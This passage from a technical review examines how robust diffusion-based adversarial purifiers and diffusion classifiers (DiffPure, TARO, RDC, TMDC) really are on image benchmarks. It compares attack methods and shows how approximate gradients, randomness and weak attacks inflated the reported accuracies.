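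Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients without the solver. A few large denoising steps can remove as much noise as many small ones, so they differentiated directly through a shorter chain that fitted in memory and used its gradient to attack the full defence. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter chain. The approximate gradient therefore produced a much stronger attack than the solver's theoretically exact one. They found the same problem in SODEF, whose designers had also used the adjoint method. With direct gradients, its accuracy was 49.28%, lower than Croce and colleagues had found with their transfer attack.

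The choice of attack also mattered. With the better gradients, AutoAttack still left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that Nie and co-authors had found cases where that version was less effective against DiffPure than the standard one.

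BPDA did even worse against DiffPure, leaving accuracy at 81.45%. It had worked on PixelDefend, which barely alters an image, but DiffPure alters images far more. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured an average L2 distance of 1.08 between adversarial images and their originals before purification, and 3.64 after it. Purification moves the images further from the originals, so it can't be working by undoing the perturbation, despite its name. This also means that the classifier's gradient alone is a poor guide to the gradient of the whole system. GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising, had kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA, and Lee and Kim reduced this to 24.06%.

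*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem without shortening the chain. It runs the purification once and saves only the image after each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time, differentiating through it and discarding the intermediate results before moving to the next, so the memory needed for differentiation hardly grows with the number of steps.

DiffAttack also adds a term to the attacker's loss to deal with vanishing gradients. The purifier adds noise to an image in steps, then removes it in steps. The extra term rewards larger differences between the images from these two phases at the same noise level, which gives the attack a signal in the middle of the chain as well as at the end. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 71.29% to 45.31% with one classifier and from 70.64% to 46.88% with a smaller one.

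Kang and colleagues' comparison shows that testing a randomised classifier with gradient-free attacks can fail to reveal gradient masking. SPSA, the score-based attack that had defeated PixelDefend, left the smaller system with 83.37% accuracy, and Square Attack left it with 82.81%. Both were far weaker than even the attack that used flawed adjoint gradients. An evaluator who used them to check for gradient masking would have found the white-box attack stronger and concluded that nothing was wrong, as the deep Bayes classifier's designers did.

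Li, Sun and colleagues then showed that exact gradients were enough without a special loss. They ran ordinary PGD for 200 steps, averaged 20 draws at each step, and attacked 512 test images three times. DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind no longer helped the attack. Three teams using different methods thus measured accuracy between 45% and 47%, about 25 points below the original figure.

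Their tests also suggest that the long denoising chain adds little robustness. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one. Vanishing gradients can't explain the robustness of the one-step version. Since the 100-step version was about as robust, vanishing gradients probably explain little of its robustness under this attack either.

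### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

All of these attacks average gradients over random draws, so they may all miss the same adversarial examples. Averaging works well if one perturbation can fool the classifier under most draws. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this condition often fails for diffusion purifiers, because different draws are vulnerable to different perturbations.

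An attacker who maximises the average loss over random draws can miss an attack that usually succeeds. Suppose the attacker chooses a number r between −1 and 1. For 60% of the draws, the loss is −(r − 1)² and the classifier errs when r is above 0.5. For the other 40%, the loss is −(r + 1)² and the classifier errs when r is below −0.5. The average loss is highest at r = 0.2, where the classifier never errs. An attacker who ignored the smaller group and set r = 1 would succeed 60% of the time.

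DiffHammer looks for the larger group. At each step it estimates which sampled draws a single perturbation could fool together, and gives those draws more weight in the average. To save time, it differentiates through the purification for only one representative draw. Wang, Fu and colleagues also changed how they counted successes, because an attacker can keep submitting the same image, as with the deep Bayes classifier. They measured both the average accuracy per submission and the share of images that DiffPure classified correctly in all ten submissions. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 4/255, half the usual bound.

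| Attack on DiffPure | Average per submission | Correct in all ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD with EOT | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

The selective attack lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 points, but counting ten submissions instead of one lowers it by about 30. Even without an attack, DiffPure mislabels almost a quarter of images at least once in ten tries. At the usual bound of 8/255, 46.3% of the attacked images fooled DiffPure under some draws but not others. Judging those images by a single try overstated the robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

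Instead of averaging over random noise draws (EOT), Liu and Wei fixed the draws and used the same ones to compute the attack and to test it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their diffusion purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD without averaging, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with fixed draws. On ImageNet at 4/255, a purifier kept 63.7% under BPDA with random draws and 29.5% with fixed ones. They also cite *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which reports 16.8% on CIFAR-10 in a similar evaluation.

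Liu and Wei explain the drop by comparing the directions of the attacks. With random draws, an EOT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the perturbation computed for the draws the classifier then used. Perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had a correlation of 0.08. They conclude that EOT here is closer to a transfer attack than to a true white-box attack, because it optimises against an average system and is then tested on one instance of it.

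They call everything above the fixed-draw figure gradient masking, which goes too far for an attacker who gets only one try. The standard white-box assumption denies the attacker knowledge of the random draws. For a perturbation δ and a set of draws ξ, the two kinds of attack are related by

max over δ of P(error) ≤ average over ξ of ( max over δ of error )

The left side is the highest error rate an attacker can cause without knowing the draws, and the right side is the rate for an attacker who knows them. Suppose there are three equally likely draws, each vulnerable to a different perturbation. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, so the accuracy with fixed draws is 0%. An attacker who doesn't know it succeeds one time in three, even with a better gradient. The randomness therefore protects against one submission but gives very little protection against ten, because the chance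 that the classifier gets all ten right is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

DiffPure's true accuracy against a single submission therefore lies between its true fixed-draw accuracy and the 46% measured with random draws. The fixed-draw accuracy is uncertain because the measured values, 23.7% and 16.8%, are only upper bounds. The range is also approximate because the experiments used somewhat different settings. Still, DiffPure does more than hide gradients, since it raises a network's robust accuracy from 0% to roughly 20% with fixed draws.

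Liu and Wei attribute this remaining robustness to compression. With fixed draws, the purifier shrinks a small ball of images around a photograph to about a quarter of its radius. This also shrinks a perturbation, making it less likely to cross the network's class boundary. Across several samplers and noise levels, stronger compression went with higher fixed-draw accuracy. At 100 noising steps, DDIM shrank distances to 28% of their original size and kept 10.9% accuracy. The standard sampler shrank them to 23% and kept 23.7%, and a version without the noising stage shrank them to 20% and kept 34.9%. Compression protects the discriminative network behind the purifier. A generative classifier that compares likelihoods never passes a compressed image to another network, so it would need a different source of robustness.

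A defender can counter repeated submissions by purifying several copies of the image and taking a majority vote. If each copy gets the right label 60% of the time, a vote over many copies will almost always be right. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute much of the reported robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and single-draw tests, and they also attack the voting version. They argue that an attack through the whole system mainly affects the diffusion model rather than the classifier, causing the purifier itself to produce adversarial images. To beat the vote, they adapt an optimisation method designed to defeat watermarks in deepfakes. It makes "systemic" perturbations that fool the purifier under most draws. These are smooth, low-frequency changes, which are hard for a denoiser to separate from natural image content.

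### Purifiers in 2026

Diffusion purifiers can still help against attackers who don't know about them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, placed purifiers in front of an AI agent that reads a web-shop page and picks a product. The attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and could change a product photo by up to 64/255. With a diffusion purifier, the agent kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 attacked pages. It kept at most 40.0% with simpler steps, such as JPEG compression, that harmed accuracy on unaltered pages no more than the diffusion purifier did. These figures don't apply to an attacker who knows the defence. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% once the attackers optimised through the compression.

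The strongest recent claim against adaptive attackers comes from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, who returned to running an optimisation for every input. TARO starts from the input image and updates it step by step. At each step it adds a small and a large amount of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The lightly noised version, u_f, keeps fine details but may keep some of the perturbation as well. The heavily noised one, u_c, loses more of both. TARO then moves the image towards the target

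u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

where γ sets how much fine detail to restore. With γ = 1 the target is simply u_f. In their tests against L∞ attacks, accuracy was highest at γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions. An ordinary network classifies the final image. A variant called TARO-2-AA also uses a second model, which has learned what adversarial perturbations look like.

Wesego and Rooshenas tested this variant with DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for both DiffPure and a one-step purifier, while TARO-2-AA kept 90.1%. They ran the attack on only 64 images, in three trials, because it took so much computation. With 64 images, sampling error alone is about 7 points in either direction. The attack also falls outside the usual threat model because it uses a measure of perceptual similarity to guide its changes, instead of an L∞ or L2 limit. DiffPure's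 0% therefore doesn't replace the 46% at 8/255, and TARO-2-AA's 90.1% isn't comparable with that 46%.

In the main L∞ test at 8/255, the basic version, TARO-2, kept 88.27% accuracy under PGD with EOT, but Wesego and Rooshenas approximated the gradient of the purification with a single step. They also ran a version of AutoAttack on 128 images that differentiated through the complete optimisation. TARO-2's accuracy fell to 71.09%, so the approximation had probably made it look substantially more robust than it was. TARO-2-AA kept 87.50% under the same attack.

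The same paper shows how much such an approximation can matter. CLIPure, an earlier purifier that optimises an image's representation by gradient descent, had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack. Unrolling its loop requires second derivatives, because every step already uses a gradient. By default, the programming library PyTorch treats a gradient computed inside such a loop as a constant, so the attack still runs but doesn't account for how the input changes the optimisation. When Wesego and Rooshenas changed this setting, CLIPure's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0%, and a second version's fell from 88.0% to 0.0%.

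TARO-2-AA passed this test, and its 87.50% is well above the 65–72% that the same paper lists for adversarially trained networks. But the fully unrolled test used AutoAttack, which had left DiffPure's accuracy 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. The model of adversarial perturbations may also be a weak point, because it learned from examples that existing attacks produced, and an adaptive attacker would search for perturbations that it fits poorly.

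## The Robust Diffusion Classifier and its 75.67% claim

Purifiers pass their cleaned image to an ordinary network, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the purifiers' weakness to that network. In their tests, attacks never made the diffusion model output an image of a different class, but enough of the perturbation survived to fool the network. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), posted in 2023 and published in 2024, instead uses a single diffusion model to adjust the image and then pick the label. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75.67% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 8/255, more than any adversarially trained network in the comparison. The DiffBreak team later argued nearly the reverse about purifiers, that attacks mainly affect the diffusion model. If they are right, removing the ordinary network solves less of the problem.

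### From noise prediction to a label

A diffusion classifier picks the class label that best helps the model predict noise added to the image. The correct label usually makes the prediction more accurate, because it carries information about what lies under the noise. If L_y is the squared error for class y, weighted by w and averaged over the noise ν and its strength t, the probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp(−L_y) / Σ_c exp(−L_c), where L_y = E[ w · ‖ν̂(xₜ, t, y) − ν‖² ]

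This is Bayes' rule for equally common classes, with the ELBO in place of log p(x|y). It gives the model's exact probabilities if the ELBO falls short of log p(x|y) by the same amount, possibly zero, for every class, because the common factor cancels. A shortfall that differs between classes distorts the probabilities.

Take three classes and three noise strengths, with weights that favour weak noise:

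| Class | Error, weak noise (w = 3) | Error, medium noise (w = 2) | Error, strong noise (w = 1) | Average weighted error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 5 | (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4 | 70.5% |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 5 | (6 + 4 + 5)/3 = 5 | 25.9% |
| Ship | 3 | 3 | 6 | (9 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7 | 3.5% |

In this example, the errors for cat and dog differ only at the weak noise level. An attacker can make the two classes tie by raising the cat's error at that level from 1 to 2.

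Chen and colleagues use every noise strength and draw random noise once at each. Skipping most of the strengths hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robust accuracy considerably. Running the model for ten classes at every strength takes 9.76 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. To save time, they used "multi-head diffusion", which changes the model's last layer to predict the noise for all ten classes in one pass.

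Chen and colleagues' attempts to train this model show that neither Bayes' rule nor the architecture was enough to make the classifier robust. With the usual training, it classified only 60% of images correctly, because its predictions for the ten classes were almost identical. When they trained it on the labels with a cross-entropy loss, it reached 82.48% accuracy on test images but 0% robust accuracy, and the images it generated looked like noise. In the end they trained it to copy the predictions of a standard diffusion model. They hypothesize that learning to remove noise forces a model to extract robust features.

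Later work gives the hypothesis partial support. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. They fixed the noise so that randomness could not make the features look more robust than they were. This classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive with adversarially trained networks.

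### Likelihood maximisation

The diffusion classifier alone kept 35.94% accuracy at 8/255. Chen and colleagues calculate that an ideal diffusion model would be fully robust, and they traced the shortfall to noise-prediction errors that were much larger than the ideal model's on adversarial images. They therefore adjust each image to reduce this error before they classify it. The correct label is unknown at that point, so they use the model's prediction without a label:

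minimise over x̂: E[ w · ‖ν̂(x̂ₜ, t) − ν‖² ], with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Reducing this error raises the ELBO for the image as a whole, which is why it is called likelihood maximisation. RDC takes five gradient steps with momentum. Each step uses one random noise strength and one draw of noise, instead of averaging over all strengths.

If the limit on x̂ is too tight, the image cannot leave the region where the model is wrong, and if the limit is too loose, the image can drift into another class. The attacker may move the image by up to 8/255 and the optimisation may move it by another 8/255, so the image that RDC classifies can lie up to 16/255 from the original. At best the optimisation cancels the attack, but the attacker may find a starting point from which the optimisation carries the image further in the wrong direction. To search for such a point efficiently, the attacker has to know how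 the optimisation's output depends on its input.

That response involves second derivatives. Without the momentum and the limit, one step of size γ is

x̂ = x − γ · g(x), with derivative dx̂/dx = I − γH

where g is the gradient of the noise-prediction error and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Five steps multiply five such matrices together. Differentiating a gradient of a large network takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues used BPDA as their standard attack, with the identity function as the stand-in. This replaces every I − γH with I.

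The error in this approximation can grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each step halves changes in one pattern of pixels and enlarges changes in another by a fifth. After one step, a change in the second pattern has 2.4 times the effect of an equal change in the first, and after five steps it has about 80 times the effect. BPDA treats the two patterns as equal however many steps there are, so an approximation that is tolerable for one step becomes badly wrong by the fifth.

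### The results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested every defence on the same 512 images. The table includes StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

| Defence | Unaltered images | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
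| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Likelihood maximisation before an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

RDC leads the best adversarially trained network in L∞ by 4.77 points, or about 24 images, but sampling error alone is nearly 4 points either way. In L2, it is less robust than the network trained against L2 changes. But RDC does well in both norms without training for either, whereas each adversarially trained network is clearly weaker outside the norm it was trained for. Earlier generative classifiers did far worse in L∞. JEM's robust accuracy was 8.20%, and SBGC and HybViT were both at 0%.

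Likelihood maximisation adds about 40 points of L∞ robustness, so more than half of the claimed 75.67% depends on the component that is hardest to attack. This slightly understates its effect, because the diffusion classifier alone scored 35.94% with a standard diffusion model, while the 75.67% comes from the faster multi-head version. With the standard model, RDC scored 80.07%. The L2 result depends much less on likelihood maximisation, since the diffusion classifier alone, which attackers can differentiate directly, kept 76.95%.

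Chen and colleagues also ran smaller tests on other datasets. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RDC's robust accuracy was 53.12% at 8/255, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from nine broad ImageNet categories, at 4/255, RDC scored 58.40% and the best such network scored 56.64%, a difference of four or five images. The diffusion classifier alone scored 39.06% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 is the harder task. This could be chance, given so few images, or the attack could have been too weak.

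### The case against gradient masking

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that their attacks lacked usable gradients, and tested for this problem in more ways than most defence designers do.

Their best evidence is a direct comparison of BPDA with exact gradients. They had only enough memory to differentiate through one optimisation step, so they attacked a version of RDC that takes one step. Its robust accuracy was 69.92% under BPDA and 69.53% with exact gradients, a difference of two images. That single step raises robust accuracy from about 36% to about 70%, so the exact-gradient test covers roughly 34 of the 40 points that likelihood maximisation adds.

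They also designed an attack against the optimisation itself. If an adversarial image already has a low noise-prediction error, likelihood maximisation has little reason to move it. Their Lagrange attack therefore minimises

log p(y|x) + λ · E[ w · ‖ν̂(xₜ, t) − ν‖² ]

where y is the correct label. The first term pushes the classifier away from y, and the second keeps the image likely under the model. They tried λ = 0, 1 and 10 for each image and counted a success if any of the three worked. RDC kept 77.54%, slightly more than under ordinary BPDA.

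To measure randomness, they computed each gradient ten times for 100 images and compared the directions. RDC's gradients hardly changed direction between runs, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%, where 100% means identical directions. By their measure, DiffPure's gradients were more than 640 times as random. Averaging over more draws did not help the attacker. On 64 images, RDC's accuracy under attack was 68.75% whether the attack used one, five or ten draws per step. RDC's gradients had not vanished, since their average size was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, within the range of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for four adversarially trained networks.

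The multi-head model trained with cross-entropy serves as a control. It has the same architecture and adds the same kind of noise, yet the attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, so noise alone was not enough to defeat the attack.

In another experiment they replaced likelihood maximisation with DiffPure, which scored 53.52% with an ordinary network behind it and 69.92% with the diffusion classifier. This suggests the diffusion classifier adds robustness of its own, whichever purifier comes first. But the test was probably too weak for a randomised purifier, because DiffPure with an ordinary network scored only 44.53% in their main comparison, which used PGD with exact gradients.

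### Where the checks fall short

Exact gradients and BPDA agreed for one step, but the headline result uses five. Chen and colleagues conclude from the one-step test that BPDA is sufficient for RDC in general. The test doesn't rule out that the approximation gets worse with more steps. The four extra steps raise accuracy under BPDA by about 6 points, and some or all of that gain could come from a less accurate gradient.

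Chen and colleagues also don't state which gradients they compared when they measured randomness. If they measured the five-step version, they must have used BPDA, because they could not compute its exact gradients. A BPDA gradient passes only through the diffusion classifier, which averages over every noise strength and so gives nearly the same gradient each time. The random noise strengths in likelihood maximisation affect the gradient only by changing the image that reaches the classifier. RDC's gradients were about as stable as those of the diffusion classifier alone, as one would expect if the measurement skipped likelihood maximisation. The same applies to the gradient sizes and to the 64-image test.

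The Lagrange attack fooled about ten fewer images than the standard BPDA attack, which is odd. With λ = 0 it only minimizes the probability of the correct class, and two more attempts per image can only help. But the standard attack used the full AutoAttack, which uses several losses, so the Lagrange version may have been weaker for reasons unrelated to λ. This particular attack did no better, but that is poor evidence that adversarial images with high likelihood are rare.

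Randomness also plays a larger part in likelihood maximisation than the gradient measurements suggest. Chen and colleagues report two versions of it. One averages over all noise strengths at every step, and the other picks a single strength at random, which is faster. In front of an ordinary network, the averaging version kept 2.34% under BPDA and the random version 71.68%. They explain the difference by smoothing. For a single step, leaving out constants, the two versions classify on average as

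E over ν of f( x − γ · E over t of g ) and E over ν and t of f( x − γ · g )

where f is the classifier. In the second expression the average over t lies outside f, so the randomness smooths the classifier's output and can remove small regions of error. That would be real robustness against an attacker who gets one try. But random steps also make the attacker's gradient noisier and less accurate, which would raise the score without making the system more robust. Chen and colleagues reply that they accounted for the randomness by averaging over 100 draws, but they support this with the measurements of gradient direction and not with a new robust accuracy.

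The full RDC depends less on this randomness. With a standard diffusion model, its accuracy under attack was 73.24% with the averaging version and 80.07% with the random one, so random noise strengths added only about 7 points. This is a good argument for RDC, because BPDA almost completely defeated the averaging version when it was placed before an ordinary network, but not when it was placed before the diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues suggest that likelihood maximisation moves images to where the diffusion model is accurate, which would not necessarily help an ordinary network. However, they did not attack the averaging version with exact gradients, so the 73.24% figure still depends on BPDA's approximate gradients.

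Using AutoAttack is a further weakness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* questions both approximating the gradient and relying on AutoAttack in tests of diffusion purifiers. The main test of RDC does both. Chen and colleagues avoided both when they attacked DiffPure. They ran PGD for 200 steps with exact gradients, ten draws per step and a large step size. They had good practical reasons for the difference, but they still attacked the rival defence more thoroughly than their own.

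### Two attacks that barely lowered accuracy

Under StAdv, the diffusion classifier scored 93.55% on 512 images, exactly its accuracy on the unaltered versions. Networks trained against L∞ or L2 changes fell below 6% in the same test. The diffusion classifier lost more than 57 points under the L∞ attack, and most test sets contain at least a few images so close to a class border that almost any attack will fool the classifier. Diffusion classifiers may be unusually good at handling small shifts in position, but it is at least as likely that the StAdv attack failed to optimise on this kind of model.

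An ordinary network preceded by likelihood maximisation kept 87.50% accuracy under StAdv, just below its 87.89% on unaltered images, which also suggests that the attack failed. Testing wider bounds would help separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only one bound, 0.05.

The paper's claim about unseen threats depends heavily on the StAdv column. Averaged over L∞, L2 and StAdv, RDC scores 82.38% and the best baseline in the main comparison scores 50.26%, a lead of 32 points. Without StAdv, RDC averages 78.85% and the best adversarially trained network averages 70.32%, so the lead shrinks to 8.5 points.

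The result was similar for feature matching, the attack that completely defeated the CIFAR-10 version of the deep Bayes classifier by making an image imitate one from another class. Chen and colleagues adapted it to match the class scores of a target image and combined it with AutoAttack. RDC then scored 90.04%, one image more than its 89.85% on unaltered images. When they added AutoAttack's usual losses, RDC scored 86.72%, 11 points above its score against those losses alone. They reasonably point out that RDC has no detector, so an attacker gains nothing by matching another image's scores exactly. But an attack that doesn't lower accuracy is no evidence of robustness, particularly when a simpler attack fools many more images.

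### An independent attack on likelihood maximisation

Wang and colleagues, who designed the DiffHammer attack on purifiers, also attacked likelihood maximisation. They placed the five-step, random version in front of an ordinary network and computed exact gradients through all five steps. They used Hessian-vector products, which compute the effect of H on a given direction without storing H. The table shows average accuracy per submission. ImageNette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

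| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.77% | 68.09% | 96.41% |
| BPDA | 55.27% | 41.45% | 28.28% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 32.56% | 47.58% | 51.41% |
| PGD, exact gradients | 17.99% | 48.57% | 55.31% |
| DiffHammer | 16.15% | 41.11% | 26.25% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 55% under BPDA but 18% under PGD with exact gradients, so BPDA overstated it by 37 points. The optimisation has the same number of steps as in RDC, and Chen and colleagues had measured 71.68% for almost the same system. The two experiments don't match exactly, because Wang and colleagues drew the noise strengths from a narrower range, the middle fifth of the scale, and averaged over ten submissions. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 72% to 18%, because accuracy under BPDA was still 55% in the new experiment.

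The result also mostly settles the argument about smoothing, because exact gradients would not have found so many adversarial examples if random noise strengths had removed them. Random noise strengths may still help somewhat, since 16–18% is higher than the averaging version's 2.34%.

BPDA was sometimes a stronger attack than exact gradients. Attacks with exact gradients left accuracy 27 points higher than BPDA did on ImageNette, and about 7 points higher on CIFAR-100. BPDA was also stronger on CIFAR-10 when Wang and colleagues put likelihood maximisation in front of an adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 56.87% under BPDA and 69.37% under PGD with exact gradients. The network alone had a robust accuracy of 60.0%, so likelihood maximisation made it slightly less robust. Which gradient works better evidently depends on the classifier behind the likelihood maximisation, so an evaluator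 has to try both.

Wang and colleagues attacked only the first half of RDC, likelihood maximisation. They concluded that it does not provide reliable robustness, and conjectured that RDC's robustness comes mainly from the diffusion classifier. That conjecture is hard to reconcile with the diffusion classifier's accuracy under attack, which is 35.94% on its own. For the 75.67% to be correct, adding likelihood maximisation would have to raise the classifier's accuracy by about 40 percentage points, even though likelihood maximisation with an ordinary network reaches just 16%.

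The purifier may remove much of the perturbation, and what remains may fool an ordinary network but not a diffusion classifier, which did well against L2 changes of limited size. The one-step test with exact gradients, at 69.53%, supports this explanation. However, that test used AutoAttack. When likelihood maximisation was attacked on CIFAR-10, also with exact gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy nearly 15 points higher than PGD did. The one-step figure may therefore also be too high.

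Neither team attacked the five-step RDC with exact gradients. Chen and colleagues didn't have enough memory to compute them, but Wang and colleagues showed how to differentiate through the five steps. The diffusion classifier that follows those steps is also differentiable, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through both, although each attack step would require hundreds of passes through the model.

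### The Truth Maximization Diffusion Classifier

A second diffusion classifier has higher reported scores but a much weaker evaluation. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) builds its classifier from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public text-to-image model. The classifier turns each CIFAR-10 class into a text prompt and compares the noise-prediction errors as RDC does. To save time, it computes the errors for all ten classes at 50 noise strengths, drops the five worst classes and uses 500 strengths for the rest. It does not use likelihood maximisation.

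The paper's own contribution is a form of adversarial training that creates adversarial versions of the training images, pairs each with a prompt for its correct label, and trains the model to predict noise more accurately on them. The name Truth Maximization Diffusion Classifier (TMDC) refers to this step. To reduce the resources needed, the training changes only a small set of added weights. TMDC scored 82.81% against L∞ attacks and 86.05% against L2 attacks, both with a bound of 0.05.

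These figures come from transfer attacks. The paper computes every adversarial image on a ResNet50, an ordinary image network, and tests the diffusion classifiers on the same images. It calls some of these attacks white-box, but they are white-box only for the ResNet50. No attack used the diffusion model's gradients, so the 82.81% is not comparable with RDC's 75.67%.

The untrained version kept 79.52% accuracy under the transferred AutoAttack at an L∞ bound of 0.05, or almost 13/255. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier kept 35.94% at the smaller bound of 8/255 when the attacker used that classifier's own gradients. The two classifiers use different diffusion models, but the larger perturbation should have done more damage. It probably did less because the attack was aimed at another network.

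The headline result comes from AutoAttack, which was weak here even for a transfer attack. AutoAttack is normally stronger than ordinary PGD on the network it targets, but its images transferred less well. PGD images reduced the untrained classifier's accuracy to 42.30% and TMDC's to 70.02%. TMDC's reported accuracy may also be slightly inflated, because the paper picked the version that did best on the test images, after 200 training steps. By 3,000 steps, L∞ accuracy was lower than before training began.

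The L2 result of 86.05% doesn't show greater robustness than RDC's 82.03%, because its bound of 0.05 is a tenth of the 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used.

The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that images which fool one ordinary network often fool another but are much less effective against a diffusion classifier. The transferred AutoAttack images reduced two other ordinary networks to 0% accuracy, while the diffusion classifier still labelled most of them correctly. This resistance would help against an attacker who doesn't know what kind of classifier is in use.

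### The adversarial-training baseline

The 70.90% baseline for RDC comes from a method called DM-AT, which uses a diffusion model to generate many extra training images, then trains an ordinary network on adversarial versions of both the generated and real images. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so classifying an image takes a single pass through the network. Huang and colleagues still treated DM-AT as the state of the art in February 2026 and listed several later methods that build on it.

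Their own version also uses the diffusion model's internal features. During training, they push the network's features for an adversarial image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. This improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, without adding computation when the network is in use. The partly robust features that Chen and colleagues hoped to exploit in a generative classifier can also improve a discriminative one.

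The 2026 paper on TARO lists adversarially trained networks at 65–72% for the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. RDC's 75.67% would beat the top of that range by less than 4 points. The fast version of RDC takes 1.43 seconds per image, more than a hundred times as long as an adversarially trained network.

RDC's score is also less reliable than the baseline's and could fall further under a stronger attack. The baseline is an adversarially trained network with no random draws or test-time optimisation, so AutoAttack can follow its exact gradient. RDC has both features. RobustBench excludes models with either one, and Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks have frequently broken such models. An attack that fooled RDC on 25 more of the 512 images would erase its lead over the baseline's 70.90%.

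## Whether a good model of the data guarantees robustness

Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of their plain diffusion classifier to errors in its model of images. If they are right, a better model should make the classifier more robust, and a perfect model should make it resist every attack within the usual bounds.

When p(x|y) is exact, Bayes' rule gives the most accurate classifier possible, but only on inputs that occur in the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) separates two cases. If real inputs can fall anywhere in the input space, such a classifier has no adversarial examples. If they leave gaps, as photographs do, a classifier can label every possible photograph correctly and still be wrong on an altered one that lies in a gap. Diffusion models partly address this, because their training adds noise to every image and so includes inputs from the gaps. But random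 noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose.

### A perfect model that has stored the test images

Chen and colleagues worked out how a diffusion classifier would behave if its noise-prediction error were as low as possible on a finite set of labelled images. Its score for class y is

score(y) = −E[ r · ‖x − m‖² ]

where m is a weighted average of the stored images of class y, and r is the ratio of signal to noise, which is largest when the noise is weak. An image gets more weight the better it explains the noised input. If the noise has variance 1 and the squared distances from the noised input to two stored images are 10 and 16, the first gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of the second. Under weak noise nearly all the weight goes to a single image. Since r is largest there, the classifier works much like a nearest-neighbour lookup.

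This ideal classifier scored 100% under AutoAttack at both 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. But Chen and colleagues define the optimum over the training and test sets together, so the classifier has already stored the original of every attacked image with its correct label. The attacker has to bring the image closer to pictures of another class than to that original.

That is very hard with standard datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the L∞ distance between each image and the closest image of another class in four datasets. Apart from a few noisy examples, the gaps were three to seven times the usual attack limit. A nearest-neighbor classifier using L∞ distance needs a gap of only twice the limit to be safe. The ideal classifier uses L2 distance, so this guarantee doesn't transfer exactly, but gaps this large make the 100% unsurprising.

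The main difficulty is classifying new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a "misalignment problem", in which an image lies closer to an example of another class than to any example of its own, even though the classes are well separated. A lookup of the nearest training example misclassifies such an image even without an attack, and a diffusion model that was optimal on the training images alone would have the same problem. The trained classifier's 35.94% in L∞ therefore falls short of 100% partly because the ideal classifier already had the correct labels for the images it was tested on, and no improvement in training could close that part of the gap.

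### Three generative classifiers that scored near zero

In the same paper, three earlier classifiers with a generative component had almost no robustness to L∞ perturbations of size 8/255. They use their generative models in different ways, so their failures are not equally strong evidence against the theory.

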